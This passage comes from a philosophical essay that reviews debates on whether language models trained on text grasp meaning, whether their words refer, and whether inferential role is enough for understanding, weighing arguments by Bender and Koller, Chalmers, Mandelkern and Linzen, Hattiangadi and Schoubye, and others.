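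They argue that O must fail eventually because people constantly think of new things to say, so a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. Block's look-up table does have to memorise its replies, but a system that finds compact regularities in the text can respond to messages that nobody has sent before. The octopus story cannot settle whether those regularities amount to meaning, so the argument works only if premises 1 and 3 hold without the story.

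### Is the definition too demanding?

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) draws on a distinction from the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice between linguistic meaning, which is what an expression means regardless of context, and speaker meaning, which is what somebody intends to communicate by using it. Someone who finds a scrap of paper with the words "The key is under the mat" grasps the linguistic meaning but not the speaker meaning, because she has no idea whose key it is or whether the writer was joking. Linguistic meaning is enough for semantic understanding as most people would use the term, although Premise 1 can seem to require knowing what the writer intended.

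But Bender and Koller draw the same distinction. Besides M, they define a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their standing meanings, and they claim that nobody can learn C from form either. So the complaint does not refute them, but it does shift attention to standing meanings. They assume only that standing meanings have interpretations, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. Philosophers who think meaning consists in the inferences between expressions would not accept this condition. Bender and Koller answer that such a view ignores a core function of language, conveying communicative intents. That is a reason to prefer their definition, but it isn't evidence about LLMs, and a reader with a different theory of what fixes meaning need not accept premise 1.

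They also say that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Plenty of competent speakers would fail that test for "titanium" or "pancreas", and nobody concludes that they don't know the words. But these speakers can pick out many other things and, like the person who has never seen a zebra, can build on those, while O has nothing to build on.

### Traces of the world in text

Chalmers (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Think?*, argues that premise 3 conflates entailment with evidence. He agrees that text doesn't entail its meaning, since the same body of text could in principle fit many interpretations. But text can still be evidence for its meaning, because people write about the world and the way the world is affects what they write. Similarly, a person's experiences don't entail that there is an external world, although the external world explains them. If people could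 conclude only what their evidence entails, nobody could learn much.

His example is a huge collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall (three stops downtown on the N, R or W line). A network that learns to predict such answers will naturally develop a structure in which stations are connected along lines. It could then treat "City Hall" as the name of one node, which would be a hypothesis, derived from text, about what the term means.

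The structure would fit a toy railway with the same layout just as well, and it doesn't show what a train is. More text would narrow the possibilities, because people also write about tunnels, fares and missing the last train home. Chalmers admits that some uncertainty about the interpretation may remain. How much that matters depends on whether a learner must connect "City Hall" with a place in Manhattan or only with the right position in a very large structure.

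Machine translation provides a rough test. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ones trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. Chalmers says that LLMs have since solved the problem, at least for pairs of human languages. If so, text alone carries enough information to match the words of one language to those of another, which is more than Harnad's dictionary example would suggest. Matching "coconut" with "Kokosnuss" still doesn't connect either word to actual coconuts, so premise 3 survives in a weaker form.

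Bender and Koller also draw on research on children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned a new word from a person who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings are good evidence that children don't learn meaning from form alone. They are weaker evidence about a network that trains on trillions of words, because a method that children cannot use might still work for a very different learner.

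### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the correct Java code on GitHub, without ever showing it what a program does when it runs. They think it would be absurd to expect such a model to execute a program. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, in which programmers write down the output that a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these, but they counted unit tests as partial grounding and said that a human developer would have to give the system the ability to recognise them. It isn't obvious why a developer would be needed, since a network that works out the grammar of Java unaided might also work out what a unit test is.

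In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of clue mathematically. In their simplest case, an assertion states that two expressions have the same value, as when a line of code asserts that 2 + 3 equals 5. They assume an ideal learner with unlimited time. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context and always gets a true answer.

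The learner does not have to find out what the values are. It only has to give every expression a representation from which a fixed procedure can tell, without asking further questions, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. If μ(e) is the learner's representation of e, δ is the procedure, and ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in the context κ, the requirement is:

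δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1 if and only if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧

In a language where each expression's value stays the same wherever it occurs, the learner can always succeed. To represent "2 + 3", it checks all possible expressions, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value, which is "5". The same search gives "1 + 4" and "10 − 5" this representation too. The search always ends because every expression matches itself.

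The guarantee no longer holds when values depend on context, as the value of "x + 1" depends on the value the program has given x. Merrill and colleagues prove that for some classes of such languages, no learner can emulate every language in the class. An expression may occur in infinitely many contexts, but the learner can make only finitely many queries about it, so two languages could agree in every context it has checked and differ in another.

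Natural languages are full of context-dependent words such as "she" and "here", so they fall outside the easy case. But the proof shows only that no single method works perfectly for every language in a class. It doesn't show that text is too poor for learning English, because a learner of English needs only one language and being mostly right is often good enough. Merrill and colleagues themselves conclude that assertions do not provide enough signal to emulate meaning fully. In other ways their learner has an easier task than an LLM, which gets no answers to queries during training and learns from text containing errors and lies. Even a perfect emulator would fall short of what Harnad wanted, because it would treat "the morning star" and "the evening star" as having the same value without identifying that value as a planet.

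### Statistics or meaning

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues that even if LLMs absorb a good deal of information about meaning from text, this is not enough for semantic understanding, because a system can carry such information without its behaviour depending on that meaning. She proposes the Functioning Criterion, under which a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its internal states help to causally explain what it does.

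Titus thinks LLMs probably fail this condition, because a simpler explanation of their behaviour is available, which she calls the Statistical Hypothesis. People use words meaningfully, so where a word occurs in text correlates strongly with what it means. A system that tracked only the patterns of occurrence would therefore produce text that looked meaningful.

Titus's main illustration comes from a famous psychology experiment. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found that simple word vectors produce the same mistake, since the averaged vector for the description lies closer to the vector for "feminist bank teller" than to the one for "bank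 teller". He took this as a sign that human judgment might rest on similar associations. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist", which explains the vectors' behaviour without any grasp of what a feminist is. A person who finds Linda typical of feminists, by contrast, is thinking about feminists rather than the word.

This is convincing for word vectors, which record little besides which words appear near each other, but less convincing for LLMs. No corpus shows what usually follows a long prompt that nobody has written before, so the model has to work out a probability some other way. It could represent the situation the prompt describes and predict from that. An LLM that did this would track the statistics by tracking the meaning, so the two hypotheses would no longer compete.

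Titus takes this possibility seriously. To support it, she says, researchers would have to identify internal states that seem to stand for something, alter them, and show that the model's behaviour changes in ways predicted by the states' meanings but not by patterns of occurrence. The computer scientist Christopher Potts had recommended such experiments. He also co-wrote the chapter on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which found no decisive reason to think that such models could never understand language. The best example Titus could find involved a version of BERT that researchers had trained further on hand-labelled sentences to detect a certain semantic structure. It therefore couldn't show that predicting text produces such states by itself. Titus argues that the Statistical Hypothesis should be the default until somebody finds these states,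 but she does not claim to have proved that LLMs lack them. That was a fair summary of the evidence in 2023, though later experiments could change which hypothesis should be the default.

Titus describes language models as piggybacking on the human ability to use language. People similarly rely on other people's words for most of what they know about Napoleon or the pancreas. But they can also connect many words to things through their own experience, which is harder to claim for a model trained only on text.

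### Thinking without senses

Many versions of the grounding objection assume that thinking depends on sensing. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, states the argument like this:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Therefore language models lack genuine thought.

He suggests that premise 1 may be false if text input counts as a sense, but he mainly argues against premise 2. He takes it to mean that, necessarily, whatever thinks at a given time was able to sense at that time or earlier. A single possible exception would make this false, and he proposes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery.

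The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina). He imagined a man created fully formed, floating in the air, with his sight veiled and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he existed, though not that he had a body. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has senses that he isn't using. Chalmers therefore considers an AI system with no inputs at all, which judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that it is therefore possible unless someone can find a reason why not.

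Thought might require senses if all concepts consist partly of sensory representations, or if all thought depends partly on the thinker's body or surroundings. According to Chalmers, the evidence in each case supports only the weaker claim that this is true of some concepts or thoughts. For example, the concept "red" plausibly depends on the senses, whereas "two" does not. An empiricist could still deny that anyone has really conceived of a mind doing arithmetic without senses, though even Aquinas, the source of the saying that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses, believed that angels could think without them.

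Chalmers concedes that there is much that a pure thinker could not fully understand. His examples include "red", "painful" and "loud", words for bodily actions such as dancing, and practical matters such as how to ride a bicycle. He thinks part of the ordinary concept of space may also belong on the list. Language would help only up to a point. A being that could read and write but had no other senses might use the word "red" knowledgeably, but it would understand the word only as Mary did in her black-and-white room, by knowing how colours relate to one another and relying on people who can see them.

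This concession may affect more words than it seems to. If a system only partly understands "stripes", it only partly understands "zebra", and much of everyday vocabulary describes how things look, feel or move. "Prime number" and "mortgage" depend less on such words. The grounding objection is therefore much stronger for some parts of language than for others, and a single verdict on whether LLMs understand English would hide this difference.

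The pure thinker is also a weaker objection to the octopus argument than to premise 2. It shows at most that a mind could exist without senses, whereas Bender and Koller are concerned with what a system can learn from text. A being that thought about arithmetic from the moment it existed didn't learn to do so by reading. The subway example is a better reply to their argument.

### Models that learn from more than text

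Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they say their argument does not apply to systems with richer training data. Even reading-comprehension questions with correct answers might teach a model some aspects of meaning. By this standard, the argument covers base models but not the chatbots built from them, which also learn from people's rankings of their answers. A ranking carries some information about whether a reply did what the person wanted, and what the person wanted is close to a communicative intent.

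Titus doubts that the rankings achieve much. On one benchmark, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was truthful about twice as often as GPT-3. Nearly all the improvement came from replies like "I have no comment" to questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. She also quotes OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT's training had no source of truth. Since then, developers have trained models on mathematical and programming problems where software checks the answer or runs the code. A model that learns from whether its programs work gets the information that the imaginary Java learner lacked, but that information is about programs, not physical objects such as coconuts.

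Images seem more likely to help a model learn what "coconut" means. Bender and Koller agree that they could, provided that something connects them with the text. In their view, a model that received photographs and sentences separately would be no better off. Captions provide the connection. On Harnad's account of the zebra, a model would not need a picture for every word, because if captioned pictures grounded enough words, it could learn the others from definitions.

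Titus disagrees, because she thinks captioned images only give a system more statistics to track. She considers the reply that a picture, unlike a word, can share properties with the thing it shows, such as the right-angled corners of a dollar bill. She answers that in many pictures the bill lies at an angle and its corners are not square, so the system is probably tracking a more complicated property of pictures, not of bills. But human eyes face the same difficulty, since a bill on a table rarely casts a rectangle on the retina, and people still see it as rectangular. Titus also mentions that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, failed in all ten attempts to draw a red ball on a blue pyramid behind a car above a toaster. That is evidence about DALL-E 2, and newer generators handle such scenes much better.

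Chalmers reports that giving language models images as well as text has a surprisingly small effect on their performance on text tasks, though one might expect a sharp improvement if understanding required images. The text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that also took images got equal or very similar results on law-school exams and other standardised tests. He also cites studies in which text-only models arranged colours and spatial directions in almost the same pattern as models trained with images. The text-only models seem to have already learned from text much of the structure that images would have shown them. A defender of grounding can reply that law exams do not test whether a model knows what red looks like.

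Chalmers ends by asking whether a text-only LLM could have sensory concepts. A computer stores an image as a string of numbers, and someone could give the LLM those numbers as text. A powerful enough LLM might then answer questions about the picture as well as a model that takes images. If the image model has a sensory concept of red, it is hard to see why the text-only model should lack one when it processes the same information in much the same way. Perhaps neither has the concept, or perhaps images play a special role inside the image model. Chalmers leaves the question open but leans towards saying that both could have it, which would mean that a model might sometimes see by reading text.

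## Whether a model's words refer to things in the world

Many philosophers of language are externalists, who hold that the meaning of a word depends on the speaker's history, community and surroundings, not only on what is inside the speaker. They think people can use a word to refer to something without first finding out what the word stands for, whereas sceptics about text-only training usually assume that a system cannot. If the externalists are right, an LLM that has never encountered a coconut might still refer to coconuts when it produces the word "coconut", since people often refer to things they have never encountered and know little about.

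### Names, chains and Twin Earth

For much of the twentieth century, a common theory was that a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that this theory fails when speakers are ignorant or mistaken. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain the point with a logic student called Luke. Luke has heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a one-sentence article, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke's only information about "Peano" therefore fits Gödel, so the theory implies that Luke's use of the name refers to Gödel. But if Luke texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he has said something false about Peano.

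Kripke suggested that a name's reference depends on the history of its use. Parents name a baby and use the name with friends, who pass it on to others. Someone far along this chain can refer to Richard Feynman even if they know only that he is a famous physicist and could not tell him apart from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words like "water". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about the stuff they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those are the liquids each community has been talking about. Putnam also pointed out that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they are wrong, so "beech"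 must refer to beeches even when they say it. Part of his explanation was that ordinary speakers defer to experts.

### Can a model join the chain?

Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's text message with an ant trail in the sand that happens to spell the same sentence. Luke has said something about Peano and the ants have not, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Suppose an LLM learns from the article Luke read and generates the same false sentence. It has no experience of Peano, but neither does Luke, so lack of experience can't be what stops its word from referring to him. Whether the word refers depends on whether the LLM belongs to the community too.

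Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer to anything, while the octopus argument was about whether a system can learn from form alone what its words refer to. They argue that a training corpus is more than form because people wrote it while talking about things, and that this history can settle what the words refer to even if a learner cannot discover it.

They don't claim to have shown that LLMs belong to the community, but they think LLMs appear to, since they converse in fairly ordinary ways. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably agree that Izzy refers to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone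 who thinks isolation rules out reference, but it is weaker evidence about LLMs, because Izzy is a human being who wants something and writes to get it.

Kripke held that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from, so exposure to the name is not enough. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark has not joined the chain of speakers that leads back to the emperor. One could object that an LLM hasn't joined the chain either, because it has no intention to use names as people do.

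Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention needed to refer can't be very demanding. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved incompleteness, but he still refers to Peano. Children use names successfully without thinking about reference or linguistic communities. At most, a speaker needs an implicit intention to go along with the community's use. They leave open whether an LLM could have such an intention.

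Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that LLMs can use names to refer even if they have no mental states, and so no intentions. He thinks the purpose of Kripke's requirement is to make sure that a speaker continues an existing use of a name instead of starting a new one. People do this by intending, when they first pick up a name, to use it as others do. After that they use it more or less automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. An LLM picks up names in training, and its developers have built it to use words the way the training text does. In Koch's view, this design provides the continuity that an intention provides in a person. He argues that the same is true of many general terms.

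Koch is probably right that Kripke's concern was continuity. But he also says that an LLM's design prevents it from deviating as Kripke did with the aardvark, which is doubtful. Anyone can ask a chatbot for a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, and the name in that story will not refer to the emperor. Koch could answer that people also name pets and characters after emperors, so the chatbot is still following the usage in its training text. But then the design ensures only that the chatbot uses "Napoleon" in one of the ways people do, and something else must determine which one.

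### An argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that only a speaker's intentions can determine this. Their argument has two premises:

1. An LLM's outputs have literal meanings only if the LLM has certain kinds of intentions.
2. LLMs do not have the right kinds of intentions.
3. Therefore the outputs of LLMs are meaningless.

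Hattiangadi and Schoubye support premise 1 with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window and thinks it is the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. She says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners had good reason to take "bat" in the sense that would make her sentence true. So her intention determines what she said, not the most natural interpretation. Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if no one intended any of these readings, nothing makes one of them correct.

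A critic can reply that an ambiguous word has two meanings rather than none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. Marks and sounds could mean anything in some possible language, and a convention ties them to a particular meaning. A speaker has to follow one set of conventions. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", for example, she follows British usage and means the back of a car, not a piece of footwear.

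Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a case that helps their opponents. If Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, she can report "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window" without knowing whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment. What her report means depends on the other speaker's intention. They think people rarely use ambiguous words this way, but perhaps LLMs always do. However, LLMs write new sentences, and most of these have no particular earlier speaker whose intention could settle what they mean.

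Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the intentions in premise 2 need not be conscious or sophisticated. Sita intends to say that a bat is in the window if her thought about a bat explains why she speaks. They argue that LLMs lack even these intentions, for several reasons. The software that cuts text into tokens relies on how often strings occur, not on what they mean, so it gives "bat" the same code whichever kind the writer had in mind. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens. Finally, if someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and says so. An LLM, they argue, has no memories about either place. It picks each token partly at random, which is why it may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

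These reasons are less convincing than the case for premise 1. The code for "bat" may always be the same, but attention can give the word different vectors in a sentence about caves and one about baseball. The argument from training looks like the redescription fallacy again. An LLM could also store information about Jackson Heights, as the network in Chalmers's subway example does about its stations. Premise 2 may still be true, because a state can carry information about the F train without being an intention to say something about it. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye haven't established the premise by describing how LLMs process tokens.

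Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider three main replies. They answer externalists like Mandelkern and Linzen by arguing that Kripke required an intention, and that a general intention to follow the community would not settle which kind of bat somebody means. Two other externalists, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, drop intentions and say that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source for the name in the training text is a famous boxer, then an LLM that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. This is a problem only if the LLM has a single body of information for the name, rather than a separate one for each Muhammad. The third reply is that a word like "and" gets its meaning from its inferential role, which Hattiangadi and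 Schoubye reject because an electrical circuit can have the same structure without meaning anything.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) offer another explanation of how an LLM's output could have meaning, comparing LLMs to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* gets its meaning from the original, even though the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy but argue that an LLM doesn't preserve the meaning of its training text. They imagine that the people who wrote the text spoke English*, a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, the LLM would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs, so they conclude that it can't be responding to what the text means.

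This thought experiment shows that an LLM's weights alone do not determine what its words mean. But externalists already think the same is true of people's internal states. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth are internally identical but mean different things by "water", and externalists do not conclude from this that their words are meaningless.

People learn a lot from LLM outputs, which may seem odd if those outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot produces "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", readers take "bat" to mean the animal rather than the sports equipment because the sentence would otherwise be useless. This account fits how people interpret text, but it doesn't help determine whether the text had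 a meaning before they read it.

### Speech acts and designers' purposes

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks that both sides make the question harder than it is. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who knows which word is the noun and which is the verb can perform a phatic act with the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and what the person said is true or false depending on whether it does. Dust that settles on a table in the shape of the same letters contains no words, because grammar played no part in forming the shape. Since LLMs are clearly sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words, including names and words like "if" and "every",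 carry their usual meanings. If a model's training text uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Onassis, the name is ambiguous, as it is when people use it.

Koch replied in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that phatic acts themselves require an intention. Austin defined a phatic act as uttering words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to mean that the speaker must intend the words to belong to that vocabulary. A person who makes the sound "go" while coughing has not said an English word, even if they know English grammar well. So if LLMs have no intentions, as Koch and Green both assume, they perform no phatic acts.

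The cough is an imperfect comparison because the person's knowledge of English played no part in producing the sound, whereas an LLM's grasp of grammar plays a large part in producing its sentences. But grammar alone can't explain why the words refer to anything. A network could learn the grammar of an invented code that nobody has ever used to say anything, and its strings would be grammatical but meaningless. For "mbwa" to refer to dogs, the string has to come from Swahili and not just resemble it, so the explanation still needs the history of the language, which Koch appeals to.

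In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) agrees with Koch that names in ChatGPT's answers refer, but he thinks Koch gives the wrong reason. He argues that training doesn't connect a model to the chain of uses behind the name "Einstein", because it uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in Kant's books, which doesn't make someone part of a conversation with Kant. Wheeler relies partly on what ChatGPT told him about how it works, which is weak evidence because he grants that it cannot introspect. His comparison also leaves out that an LLM uses what it has learned to write about Einstein.

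Wheeler himself thinks the reference comes from the designers' intentions. A thermostat that displays 70.3°F displays a truth because somebody designed it to show the temperature. He also describes sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When their bank's computer sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them in particular, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Wheeler says that the designers of LLMs likewise intended them to answer questions with true sentences, and largely succeeded. An exact copy of an LLM that came about by accident, without training on human writing, would not be telling anyone the truth.

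This avoids the intention problem, since the designers do have intentions. But an aim of producing truths can't be what gives the words their meaning, because a model that a government trained to write propaganda would produce sentences that are meaningful but false. The more modest aim of producing sentences that people can use as English also applies to the propaganda model, and it brings Wheeler's view quite close to Koch's.

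### The vector grounding problem

All of these proposals are about the words that a model produces. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, asks about the vectors inside the model as well. How could a list of numbers in a network be about Paris? Part of the difficulty is that people use "grounding" for at least five things, which Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, sets out as follows:

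- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it stands for.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with perception and action.
- Relational grounding connects a word with other words.
- Communicative grounding is the coordination by which people in a conversation make sure they understand each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects words with stored knowledge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard referential grounding as the central kind of grounding. They think a system can have it without direct contact with the world, and so without sensorimotor grounding. Relational grounding isn't enough for it, because links among words don't determine how any word connects to something that isn't a word.

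"The Vector Grounding Problem" (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a suitable causal connection, and its history of selection must give it the function of carrying that information. The second condition comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain representation by function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. Similarly, an internal state may carry information about many things, but it represents the one that explains why it was selected. A state can also misrepresent, because it can fail to perform its function, just as a heart can.

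Training an LLM selects among its internal states, because each adjustment to the weights favours states that helped to reduce the error. For a base model, the error measures only how well it predicts the next token, so a sceptic can say that its states have the function of carrying information about text. But when a model is later trained on people's judgments, raters may prefer the answer that Paris is the capital of France because it is true. A state that helps to produce that answer is then kept because of how it relates to Paris and France. Havlík writes that Coelho Mollo and Millière give this later training an important role, but allow that some models achieve referential grounding in limited domains without it. The argument is weaker if raters often prefer answers that merely sound right, because the training will then select for sounding right.

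### Theories of mind and theories of language

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that this is the wrong kind of theory for the question. A theory of what fixes meaning can concern mental states, such as a belief about Paris, or items of language, such as the word "Paris". He does not find it plausible that an LLM is a source of mental content, but he thinks it a mistake to conclude that its outputs are meaningless. Words belong to a language that existed before any particular user, and a user can rely on that language instead of supplying the meaning.

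Grindrod applies two theories of linguistic meaning. The philosopher Gareth Evans's account of naming practices distinguishes producers, who know the bearer of a name and keep the practice going, from people who merely pick the name up. Grindrod thinks that on this account an LLM can use names meaningfully but cannot be a producer. Ruth Millikan's theory is also teleosemantic but can assign functions to words themselves. Roughly, people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and that function explains what the word means.

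Grindrod's approach suits the question of whether outputs are meaningful, because that question is about language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that using an English word, rather than making a mark that looks like one, requires an intention. So the approach doesn't end the dispute over their premise 1, but it does make their claims about token vectors much less important, because it doesn't locate meaning in those vectors. For the same reason, it explains less about the model itself than Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory would if that theory were correct.

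Rhee, writing in June 2026, tries to connect the reference of words with a model's vectors. He accepts that history can connect a word with its referent, but he objects to treating reference as a single link between one word and one thing. He argues that other people can observe a whole pattern of use, which he calls a referential profile. Someone who refers to Paris, for example, can describe it, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and stay on the subject. In his account, writers leave traces of these profiles in text, and training turns them into numerical relations spread across a model's weights and vectors. The context then activates the right profile, so "The Louvre is located in" and "Paris, Texas" lead to different continuations. Rhee concludes that LLMs may have a derivative form of reference, inherited from human language, but he denies that this amounts to human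 understanding.

Profiles help with the cases of "bat" and "Muhammad", where something has to select among several uses of a word. They are less convincing as an account of reference. Luke refers to Peano even though he has almost no profile for him, and the little he has fits someone else. A profile seems closer to what a person has when they know a subject well.

### Meaningful words without understanding

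Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" and produce a true sentence about a dog without understanding a word of it. In the same way, a chatbot's sentence "Preeclampsia raises blood pressure" could be meaningful and true even if the chatbot understood nothing. Green argues that Bender and her co-authors overlook this when they infer that a text has no meaning because there is no communicative intent behind it. They may be right that the intent is missing, and this may even show that no speaker means anything by the text, but the words can still have their ordinary meanings.

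Optimists can make the opposite mistake by arguing that a model whose words refer must understand them. Mandelkern and Linzen avoid it by asking only whether the words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière also decline to say whether LLMs understand language. Havlík asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that a sentence whose words refer can be true or false, and a patient reading about preeclampsia needs to know which. But the externalist arguments work for LLMs only because reference requires so little of a speaker, so they give little support to the claim that an LLM understands what it writes.

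## Whether inferential role and competent use are enough for meaning

When Green says "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing Swahili, he can't tell that his sentence implies that an animal is making a noise, or that it conflicts with the Swahili for "The dog is silent". If someone asked him which dog he meant, he wouldn't know how to answer. According to one family of theories, connections like these give a sentence its meaning, and a person who had mastered them would understand it. These theories require more of a speaker than externalism does, so an LLM that met their requirements would have a better claim to understand what it writes.

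An expression's inferential role is the pattern of inferences and associations that links it to other expressions. Philosophers often illustrate the idea with "and", whose role consists of a few rules:

- From A and B taken separately, infer "A and B".
- From "A and B", infer A.
- From "A and B", infer B.

The word "and" doesn't stand for an object, so someone who follows the rules for drawing inferences with it may know all there is to know about its meaning. Inferential-role theories treat other words similarly. The equation F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining them, and people can think with it even if they have little idea what mass ultimately is.

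### Postage stamps

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use this kind of theory to answer the octopus argument. They say that Bender and Koller assumed rather than showed that meaning depends on reference. Many phrases, such as "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", make sense although they refer to nothing. A treaty may look like a piece of paper, but it remains in force if the paper burns. Bender and Koller could accept all of this, since they allowed communicative intents to be about imaginary worlds. The examples are a stronger objection to the view that a word means nothing unless it stands for something.

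Piantadosi and Hill's main example is "postage stamp". Stamps are usually small pieces of sticky paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass, or make them larger than a house for posting enormous parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody considered all these possibilities when learning the word, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that its referents can't determine the concept. They suggest that people call something a stamp, very roughly, if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Once people could pay for things by credit card, everyone knew immediately that they could buy stamps with one.

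That conclusion is premature, because externalists don't expect speakers to examine everything a word refers to before using it. On Putnam's account, "water" applies even to the water in lakes that nobody has discovered. But the example shows that knowing what stamps look like is a small part of knowing what they are.

To grasp "postage stamp" on this view, an LLM would have to draw the right inferences about stamps, not just recite a definition it could have memorised. From "Mia put a stamp on the letter" it should infer that somebody had probably paid for postage, but not that Mia had posted the letter. It should also infer that a postmarked stamp can't be used on a second letter, even if a collector would pay a fortune for it. It should handle cases it has never read about, too. If people in some country paid for delivery by buying a numbered ribbon and tying it round the envelope, the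 model should infer that the ribbon serves as a stamp and that reusing last week's ribbon would be cheating. One mistake would not show that it lacked the concept, because most people are unsure of some postal rules. Piantadosi and Hill think a concept can grow richer without ever passing from meaningless to meaningful. "Water" already meant something before anybody knew about H₂O, and the discovery added to its role.

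In "Meaning without reference in large language models", Piantadosi and Hill regard it as an empirical question whether predicting text can teach a network the roles that concepts play in relation to one another. They are hopeful because human concepts produced the text, so a network might recover those concepts from it, as people worked out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also say that a network's meanings depend on how its internal states relate to one another, so a description of its architecture or training data isn't enough to rule them out.

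### How much of a role can text supply?

One problem with this proposal is that association is not the same as inference. Schüle traces the use of word vectors partly to an old hypothesis in linguistics, that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold" occur in very similar contexts, yet "The soup is hot" rules out "The soup is cold". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that conceptual role theories traditionally require sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine, whereas Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that networks' vectors match people's judgments of similarity. LLMs can draw the right conclusion about the soup, but the similarity data don't show that they can.

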